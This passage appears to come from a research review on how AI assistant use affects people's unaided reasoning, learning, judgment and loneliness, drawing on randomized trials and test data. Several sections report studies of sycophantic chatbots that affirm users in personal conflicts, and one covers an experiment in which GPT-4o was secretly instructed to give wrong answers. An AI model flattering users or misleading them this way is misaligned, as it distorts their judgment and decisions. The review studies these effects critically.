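The overall score is fairly stable for such a long gap, and the correlation was still 0.33 after Parker and colleagues adjusted for cognitive ability. But the confidence score, which matters most if AI makes people too sure of themselves, did not predict the same person's score eleven years later. The two versions asked different questions and people change in their twenties, so measurement error is only part of the reason.

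Another problem is that the battery's confidence score doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The score is the absolute difference between average confidence and the percentage of right answers. If a year with an assistant moved people from ten points underconfident to ten points overconfident, their scores wouldn't change. Researchers studying AI should therefore keep the sign of the difference.

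The Cognitive Reflection Test is much shorter, with three problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time*, Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand (2018) analyzed scores from 3,302 online workers who had taken the test at least twice, typically about seven months apart. Their first and last scores correlated at 0.81. Among the quarter of workers with the longest gaps, which averaged nearly three years, the correlation was still 0.76.

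The test ranks people well, but it is poorly suited to detecting a decline. Based on the scores that Stagnaro and colleagues published, the smallest change it can detect in one person is about 1.4 problems, so a person would have to solve two fewer of the three problems for a decline to be detectable. About a third of the workers solved none of the problems the first time, so their scores couldn't fall.

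Many participants have also seen the problems before. In Haigh's *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (2016), volunteers who recognized at least one problem averaged 2.36 right answers, against 1.48 for the rest. Most of this gap probably isn't due to practice. *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018) tracked 14,053 online workers, some of whom took the test as many as 25 times, and found that each exposure added an average of only 0.024 right answers. People who are good at such problems are also better at remembering them. Among workers who had definitely seen all three problems before, those who recalled all three averaged 1.97 right answers, and those who recalled none averaged 1.10.

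Stagnaro and colleagues estimated a larger but still small gain of 0.14 per exposure. Familiarity also doesn't seem to make the scores less informative. Bialek and Pennycook (2017), in *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, checked how well the test predicted 17 other variables and found no case where earlier exposure significantly weakened the prediction.

All of this evidence predates modern chatbots. Someone who takes the test at home today can paste the problems into an assistant, and the score then measures the assistant's judgment instead of the person's.

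### Following a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses seven problems of this kind to study how people respond to bad advice. In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

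| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available, and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available, and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

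The 80% figure exaggerates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the problems wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, since the experiment assigned the assistant at random. People consulted the assistant on only 53% of the problems where it was wrong. If merely having it available made no difference, accuracy probably fell by about 27 points on the problems where they consulted it. Following bad advice also doesn't show how carefully a person examined it, since some people may have read the explanation, tried to check it and been fooled.

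Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system with a better record can be sensible. Even in this experiment, where the assistant was wrong about half the time, people who had access to it solved about 51% of the problems overall, while those who worked alone solved 46%.

People's confidence rose from 65% to 77%, more than their accuracy did, so the gap between the two widened from about 20 points to about 26. Scoring accuracy alone would show that this unreliable assistant helped slightly, but would miss that it also left people more overconfident.

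In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants for right answers and told them after each problem whether they had solved it. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Payment and feedback also helped people when they had no assistant. On the one problem everyone did without it, the success rate was 64% in the paid group and 42% in the unpaid group. On problems where the assistant was wrong, the rates were 45% and 31%. Although the paid group rejected wrong advice more often, having it available lowered their success rate at least as much, by about 19 points compared with about 12 for the unpaid group.

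Accepting a bad answer from an AI doesn't show that a person would judge any worse later without it. None of these experiments included a later test. The closest substitute is the single problem that people in the second and third experiments faced without the assistant, at a random point. Those with no time limit or payment solved it 47% of the time in the second experiment and 42% in the third, about as often as the group in the first experiment that never had an assistant. This gives no sign of immediate damage, but the samples differed, and some people got that problem before they had used the assistant.

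### Judging worse afterwards

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judged news without AI after using it. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 adults from the United States and Britain judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each session, they first judged four items alone, then discussed those items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

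The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 points while they were using it. But on new items straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may ultimately degrade people's ability to detect misinformation.

The test at the start of each session is more relevant to lasting harm, because by then people had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. Accuracy on that test fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7, which is compatible with a large decline or none. The clear drop appeared only within minutes of using the chatbot. Rani and colleagues suggest that it partly reflects short-term dependence or tiredness, and that people recover to some extent between sessions.

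The study also had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, so growing boredom with the task could have had the same effect. Harder items in the last session could also have looked like a decline. But the drop after chatbot use came almost entirely from fake items, while accuracy on real ones held steady, which suggests that something more specific happened. If people had merely become more willing to call everything real, they should have got more of the real items right.

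The study can't show which people got worse, because a single mistake on a four-item test moves a person's score by 25 points. Rani and colleagues instead sorted participants by their written comments into types such as "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers". These types aren't clearly separated, since they use the same remarks by one participant, who admitted being "fairly passive", to illustrate both.

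### Advice without an answer key

Each news item was either real or fake, so participants' answers could be marked right or wrong. There is no answer key when a woman asks an assistant whether she was wrong to stop speaking to her sister. Researchers can ask whether she later regrets her decision, have outsiders rate it, or measure how willing she is to consider that she was at fault.

Regret comes closest to the standard of fit with her own values, because she is the judge. Researchers could ask her six months later whether she would do the same again and for the same reasons. Some people also express regret in later messages to an assistant, which researchers can find in usage logs. But people tend to judge decisions by how they turned out. She may regret a reasonable decision because her sister then fell ill, or feel fine about a rash one because her sister apologized. And if the assistant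 convinced her that she was right, she may never feel regret, so researchers who rely on this measure could be most likely to miss the most persuasive bad advice.

Asking about concrete outcomes avoids some of this. The Decision Outcome Inventory covers 41 bad outcomes, such as missing a flight or running up more than $5,000 in credit card debt. It mostly counts only outcomes a person could have experienced, so people who never fly don't score better for never missing a flight. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* analysed the answers of 360 people from Pittsburgh who had also taken the A-DMC. According to UBC Sauder, better A-DMC scores correlated with better outcomes at 0.29, but with less regret at only 0.14. Outcomes may therefore be the more useful measure, although they are self-reported here and some are due to bad luck.

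Outside raters can assess the woman's decision before anyone knows how it turns out, and without knowing whether she used AI. But they usually hear only her side. They also bring their own values, so a rater who believes that family comes first may score her by that belief instead of by whether she acted on her own values. Using several raters and reporting how often they agree would at least show how much the scores depend on the rater.

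People's willingness to consider that they might be at fault is easier to measure right after a conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured it in experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to affirm what users say or believe. After sycophantic responses about a personal conflict, people felt more certain that they were in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. Adjusting for personality, age and attitudes to AI barely changed the results. One experiment also varied whether the responses sounded warm and human. This made no difference, so a more neutral tone is unlikely to solve the problem.

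These experiments are good evidence that flattering advice sways people's view of the conflict they asked about, but they measured intentions, not whether anyone apologized. To show that people had become worse at judging conflicts in general, researchers would have to let them use AI repeatedly and then have them judge a new conflict without it. That requires longer studies, such as a sycophancy trial that ran for three weeks.

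People can also be too willing to accept blame. Someone whose partner mistreats them may already blame themselves too much, and good advice would reduce that. A fair test needs some conflicts in which outsiders who have heard both sides agree that the user was at fault, and others in which they agree that the user wasn't. Good judgment would mean telling the two apart. The news study needed real items as well as fake ones for the same reason.

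Some judgments about a personal conflict can be checked for accuracy. In the A-DMC's social norms task, people estimate how many out of 100 people their age would say it is sometimes OK to steal, or to do any of 15 other undesirable things. Researchers then compare these estimates with what people actually say. They could similarly ask the woman how many of 100 strangers who read both sisters' accounts would say she was at fault, and how likely her sister is to reply if she writes. A Brier score for many such forecasts would penalize her for being confident but wrong about her sister.

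## What happens when AI is taken away after brief use?

A person who accepts an assistant's wrong answer may still reason well alone. To learn whether using AI changes what people can do without it, researchers have to test them after taking it away. They randomly assign people to practise on the same problems with or without an assistant, then give everyone the same test without one.

Because participants are randomly assigned to groups, a difference between the groups on the test without AI should come from how they practised. The AI group's scores usually drop when the assistant is taken away, but that only shows that the assistant had been raising them.

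### Fractions and reading questions

Grace Liu, Brian Christian, Tsvetomira Dumbalska, Michiel Bakker and Rachit Dubey ran three experiments of this kind for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had a chat window with GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". The window then disappeared, and both groups did the last three problems without AI. The instructions had mentioned that the assistant wouldn't be available for some problems, but not which ones. Anyone could skip a problem, and everyone earned the same amount however many they solved.

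The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and several improvements. In the third, 201 people answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They answered five with or without the assistant, then three alone.

| Unaided test | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
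| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group did worse every time, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, except for the difference in skipping in the second experiment. But the size of the gap in the first experiment is misleading.

Liu and colleagues wanted to study only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the groups were alike at the start, about 42 of the people who stayed in the AI group would have been excluded had they been in the control group.

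Those 42 people could account for the whole difference. If they solved none of the last three problems, everyone else in the AI group must have solved about 74%, as many as the control group. If the 42 solved one in five, the rest of the AI group still did about 5 points worse than the control group.

Liu and colleagues point out this flaw and designed the second experiment to remove it. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without AI. The team excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check, which removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, and this sidebar disappeared when the AI group lost the assistant. The gap in solve rates shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, or 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.36. The gap was about the same (78%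 against 85%) among people who had solved all three easy problems.

The second experiment therefore gives the better estimate for fractions. A gap of 6 percentage points on three problems means the AI group solved about one fewer problem for every five or six people.

Apart from AI access, the two groups still differed in their instructions. In the second experiment, the instructions strongly encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time. Someone who had been reading answers off the screen may have started the test without paper at hand. The reading experiment's instructions also advised the control group to take its time.

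### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant, solved 89%.

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned access to the assistant but not how people used it, and they caution that comparisons between people who used it for hints and those who used it for answers are not necessarily causal. The comparisons therefore don't establish that hints are safe or that answers cause the harm.

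The people who ignored the assistant had practised without help, just like the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher. There were only 37 of them, so luck may have played a part, but they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably worse at fractions or less motivated than average, and would have scored below the control group's average even without an assistant.

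The groups' scores on the three easy problems didn't differ significantly, but such a short test would miss moderate differences in skill, and it is a poor measure of how bored people were by the tenth problem. The control group also included people who would have asked for answers if they could, and nobody knows which people those were. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers have to randomly assign some people an assistant that gives only hints.

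### What does skipping measure?

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so participants could not improve their scores by skipping. Skipping is a more direct sign of low effort than a wrong answer, since people who try hard can still get a problem wrong. Sticking with a tedious task is also part of self-control, so a rise in skipping could matter well beyond arithmetic.

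The measure depends partly on ability, though Liu and colleagues describe it as independent, because people who don't know how to start a problem are more likely to skip it. Participants also received a fixed $2.60, so skipping, the fastest way to finish, didn't reduce their pay. Someone who skips a fraction problem under those conditions might still persist with a tax return.

The results also suggest that a minority did most of the skipping. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the test problems, and individual skip rates had a standard deviation of 0.36. The standard deviation would have been about 0.23 if everyone had been equally likely to skip each problem, and 0.40 if a fifth of the group had skipped all three problems and the rest none. So most people carried on and some stopped trying almost entirely, rather than everybody becoming slightly less persistent.

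In the fraction experiments, a skipped problem also counted as unsolved, so the solve rate and the skip rate overlap. Among attempted problems in the second experiment, the AI group solved roughly 79% and the control group 83%, so skipping explains only part of the gap in solve rates. But people can also put in less effort without skipping, for instance by typing the first plausible number. In the reading experiment, Liu and colleagues handled the most obvious cases by counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

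### Learning something new with AI

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Other trials have waited longer or taught people something new.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes the best-known school trial, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025). About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Bastani's team also tested a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, and students who used it did better on the exam than those with plain GPT-4. This is much stronger evidence for hints than the comparison in the fraction experiment, because the students didn't choose which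 version they got.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, most of them with at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which covered finding errors, explaining what code does and understanding the main concepts. The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

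The reported fall was 17% in both trials, but that is 0.19 standard deviations for the students and 0.74 for the programmers. The programmers' estimate is imprecise because each group had 26 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns, whose average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 86%. People who asked for explanations, or made sure they understood the assistant's code, scored highest. But with 26 people in six groups, each average comes from only a few programmers, and they too chose how to use the assistant.

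### One week and 45 days later

Two trials with students tested people after a longer gap and reached opposite results. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation about AI, randomly assigning them to use either ChatGPT or no AI tools. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited them back without saying why and gave them a supervised test of 20 questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

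In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes in supervised computer rooms to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about two thirds of those did. The students allowed to use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterwards, and were ahead by the same amount on a longer test a week later. Their unaided essays that week also got higher marks for style and relevance, though their lead in overall quality could be due to chance.

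| Trial | What people worked on | When they took the unaided test | Effect of AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | At once | −0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading questions | At once | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | After practice | −0.19 |
| Shen and Tamkin | An unfamiliar programming library | At once | −0.74 |
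| Barcaui | Concepts in AI | After 45 days | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | An unfamiliar technical topic | At once and after a week | +0.27 both times |

The most plausible reason for the disagreement is that students with AI spent less time on the task in one study but not in the other. Barcaui's students could study for as long as they liked, and those with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. At Middlebury, both groups spent nearly the whole 35 minutes, and the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result may not carry over to ordinary coursework, where many students use AI to finish sooner.

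Adjusting for study time reduced the gap only from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65, so Barcaui argues that study time isn't the whole explanation. But students reported their hours from memory, so the adjustment removes only part of the effect of time. It also compares students who chose to study for similar periods, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

The Brazilian trial has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, but the kinds of students who dropped out may have differed. Each student prepared one topic but was tested on all of them, so many questions covered topics the student had only heard others present. Nobody checked whether the group without AI secretly used it, although that would probably have made the gap smaller. Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but that group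 may have learned less in the first place. The students weren't tested at the start of the 45 days, and the paper's curves assume that both groups began at 100%.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 13 earlier randomized trials and found that people who had practised with AI did 0.18 standard deviations better on average on unaided tests. That average excludes the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Barcaui, which all found losses, and includes many systems that researchers had built or restricted for teaching. It is good evidence that AI can help people learn, but weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot affects someone who wants to finish quickly.

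Like the other teams, Contractor and Reyes compared styles of use, separating users who worked with the AI from those who had it do the work. On the knowledge test a week later, the first group scored 0.29 standard deviations above the control group and the second group 0.19 above it. Both estimates are too uncertain to show that the styles differ, and students again chose their own style.

### The essay study with brain recordings

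*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is probably the study that has worried the public most. They recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. As Alam summarizes it, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the result "cognitive debt".

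Weaker brain connectivity during a task isn't evidence of harm, because people who hand over part of the writing have less to do, so their brains may well be less active. Trouble recalling an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote is also unsurprising.

The claim that ChatGPT's effects last after people stop using it depends on the final session, in which people from the ChatGPT group wrote without it. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part in that session, and some of them came from the group that had been writing without tools. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticize the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and the inconsistent reporting of results, and question whether others could reproduce the analysis. Lasting effects are a reasonable hypothesis, but the larger trials with scored tests are much better evidence about what people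 can do unaided.

### Less practice, less effort or lost ability?

The lower scores in these trials could have several causes, and they have different implications for people who use AI every day.

Missed practice explains more of these results than any other factor. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. Barcaui's students with ChatGPT studied just over half as long as the others. Practice may have mattered even in the fraction experiments, which lasted about 15 minutes. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared among the practice problems. People in the control group had solved it or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while many in the AI group had only asked for the answer.

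People may also have tried less hard on problems they were able to solve. Effort makes a big difference in short online tests. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback raised people's success rate without AI by 22 percentage points, more than any gap Liu and colleagues found. If Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a bonus for each correct answer and the gaps disappeared, low effort would be the likely cause.

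Losing the assistant may itself discourage people. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than it otherwise would. The control group lost a sidebar to make the two experiences similar, but losing three worked examples is much less disappointing than losing an assistant that solves every problem. This effect should fade, perhaps within a day. In the news study by Rani and colleagues, accuracy clearly fell only on the test taken within minutes of using the chatbot, which is a hint of such fading.

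None of these trials shows that people lost an ability they already had. The programmers and the students in Brazil and Vermont were learning new material, so a low score meant they had learned less. The people in the fraction experiments already had the skill, but 15 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased something they learned at school.

Liu and colleagues warn that such effects could build up over months and years until they are hard to reverse. Whether they do depends on the cause. A student who misses practice on every assignment will fall further behind each term, even if missing it once does little harm, but there is no obvious reason for annoyance at losing the assistant to build up.

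### Secret use of AI during the test

All of these results depend on people taking the final test without AI. Researchers can enforce that in a supervised room, but Liu and colleagues tested people online, where they could only ask participants not to use AI.

The best evidence on how often people ignore such requests is fairly reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the times of 712,930 study submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but they did so in only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases.

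That 1% is an average over every kind of study, including opinion surveys, where workers gain little by cheating. About half of the assisted submissions involved questions that tested knowledge or thinking. The 1% also doesn't count the use of other chatbots, which most of these workers used.

Estimates from individual studies are higher. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had probably used AI or some other outside help, despite measures to deter them. Those participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on a similar website, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They found none among 50 Prolific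 participants asked to avoid AI, though with so few people the true rate could still be about 6%. In earlier experiments described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), such requests reduced AI use but didn't eliminate it.

The amount by which secret AI use distorts a trial depends on which group does it. The table assumes the true unaided scores are 77% and 71%, as in the second fraction experiment, and that anyone who secretly uses AI answers every question correctly.

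| Who secretly uses AI on the test | Control group's score | AI group's score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 77.0% | 71.0% | 6.0 points |
| 9% of each group | 79.1% | 73.6% | 5.5 points |
| 5% of the control group, 17.5% of the AI group | 78.2% | 76.1% | 2.1 points |
| 20% of the control group, nobody in the AI group | 81.6% | 71.0% | 10.6 points |

If both groups cheat equally by using AI after it is taken away, the harm looks only slightly smaller than it is. If people who have just been using AI are more likely to keep using it, the study can miss most of the harm. In the last row, the harm looks larger than it is, which could happen if people in the control group resented working alone and opened a chatbot.

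The third row uses rates from the Middlebury trial. Even with two supervisors in each room, about 17.5% of the students who had been allowed AI broke the rules on the first test, compared with 5% of the others. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a third of the AI group's lead on that test. If the same happened in longer studies, the people who depended most on AI would be the most likely to use it secretly, and their scores would hide the problem researchers were looking for.

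Researchers can make cheating less attractive by not paying for correct answers, but then people have less reason to try. They can also record typing and pasting, as Xu and Malkin recommend. Blocking copy and paste is less promising because it lowered the quality of answers in their Mechanical Turk study. Recording and blocking work best on long written answers. On the repeated fraction problem, someone who reads the answer, 11/20, off a phone types the same five characters as someone who worked it out.

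## What have randomized trials lasting weeks found?

In the experiments described in the last section, people lost access to their AI assistant after using it for minutes or hours. Other teams have run randomized trials lasting two to four weeks, which is long enough for habits to change. Most of these teams asked participants about loneliness and attachment, and hardly any tested how well participants think.

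### Adding AI or taking it away

Researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot, or they can recruit people who already use one and randomly assign some of them to stop. The second design is called a deactivation trial.

When researchers assign people to use a chatbot, they control which chatbot people use, what they talk about and how much they use it. They can also compare two versions without telling people which one they have. But the assigned amount of use is usually small, and someone paid to talk to a companion for ten minutes may react differently from someone who seeks one out.

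A deactivation trial studies habits that people built up on their own over months or years, but it can detect only harm that fades quickly. Suppose a year with an assistant had lowered the housing charity analyst's score on a test of unaided writing by ten points. If she regained them within two weeks of stopping, a two-week trial would show a ten-point gain. If she needed six months, the trial would show no change. So an improvement after stopping is evidence of harm that people can recover from, but a null result can't rule out lasting harm.

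### Four trials that assigned people to chatbots

Two of the trials lasted four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied ChatGPT, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot with adjustable warmth. The other two lasted three weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) studied the companion app Replika, and *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy.

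| Trial | People | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day | Text or one of two voice styles; personal, impersonal or free topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday | Five levels of warmth; emotional or political topics; with or without memory |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | At least 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games |
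| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Four conversations a week about personal dilemmas | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI |

Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial by Fang and colleagues, and so did contact with family and friends. Neither change is evidence about ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. The team points out that holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect.

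People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. But they chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might turn to ChatGPT more and also finish the month lonelier.

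Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use voice or text. After adjusting for time spent, they found that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the more expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so the adjustment removes any effect voice has through longer conversations. Like the adjustment for study time in the Brazilian trial, it also undoes some of the randomization.

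Guingrich and Graziano had a better comparison group, whose members also did a daily on-screen task involving words. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots, and both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week. After three weeks, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But 78 people finished in one group and 77 in the other, so the trial had 80% power only to detect differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That is larger than any effect on loneliness or social life in the bigger trials.

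### Warmth without benefit

Kirk and colleagues could measure much smaller effects. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that accompanies relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They then added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to vary how warm or cold the chatbot was.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off.

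A month of conversation with a warm chatbot didn't make people any healthier than a month with a cold one. Emotional health differed between the groups by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). This null result is far more informative than the one for Replika because it excludes even small effects. But it compares chatbots with each other, so the difference would still be zero if both versions did equal harm.

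People assigned to talk about their feelings and personal lives ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to talk about politics. To find out whether talking about feelings had harmed people or just hadn't helped them, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Those who talked about their feelings were no worse off than this group, while those who talked about politics were better off. This suggests a missed benefit rather than a harm, but the team hadn't randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them.

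Kirk and colleagues also report signals of growing dependency in 23% of participants, whose sadness at parting rose while their liking for the chatbot fell. But in the same classification, sadness rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both, which is more than the 23% observed. Each person's trend in sadness also rests on only four weekly ratings, so some would rise by chance.

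The comparison between groups is sounder, because chance should affect all the groups alike. The combination was about 4 percentage points more common with warm versions than cold ones, or one extra case for every 23 people. This difference is reasonable evidence that warmth increases attachment, but it doesn't identify which people became dependent.

### Three weeks of agreement

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot took their side, the neutral one offered several perspectives and the challenging one argued back.

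People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

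Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI reduces satisfaction with other people. Comparison with the group without AI can't confirm this, because that group filled in only the first and last surveys and gave no weekly ratings. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it by helping people see a friend's point of view. Either way, the chatbot's style appears to affect satisfaction, though the team had registered this outcome as exploratory.

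The trial's closest measure to judgment was intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. The sycophantic and neutral groups differed on it by only 0.01 standard deviations. With about 340 people in each group, the data are consistent with a true effect of up to about 0.15 standard deviations in either direction, so three weeks of flattery probably didn't greatly reduce humility. However, people might describe themselves as open-minded and still misjudge a quarrel.

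Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of that possibility in a separate study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person in a conflict no more than people who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These results seem partly at odds with the earlier experiments, in which sycophantic advice made people surer that they were right. But the studies measured different things, and someone can become more certain of their own position without thinking worse of the other person.

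### Fewer people without AI

A comparison group that uses no AI is becoming hard to find. Almost half of Fang and colleagues' participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. If someone already uses AI for 30 minutes a day, a trial that assigns them five more minutes compares 35 minutes with 30.

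Researchers could recruit only people who never use AI. But there are fewer of them every year, and they may be unusual in their age, work or opinion of technology, so the results might not apply to the people who use AI most. The other option is to forbid the comparison group from using AI, which for most people now means giving it up.

### Paying ChatGPT users to stop

Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants, 306 for fourteen days and 319 for one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. The team paid participants from an OpenAI research grant but states that OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis.

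Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, so not many participants used it as a companion. The table shows the differences between the fourteen-day and one-day groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Not asked |
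| Social support | +0.10 | Not asked |
| Feeling competent | No significant difference | +0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | No significant difference | +0.18 |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| General well-being | No significant difference | No significant difference |

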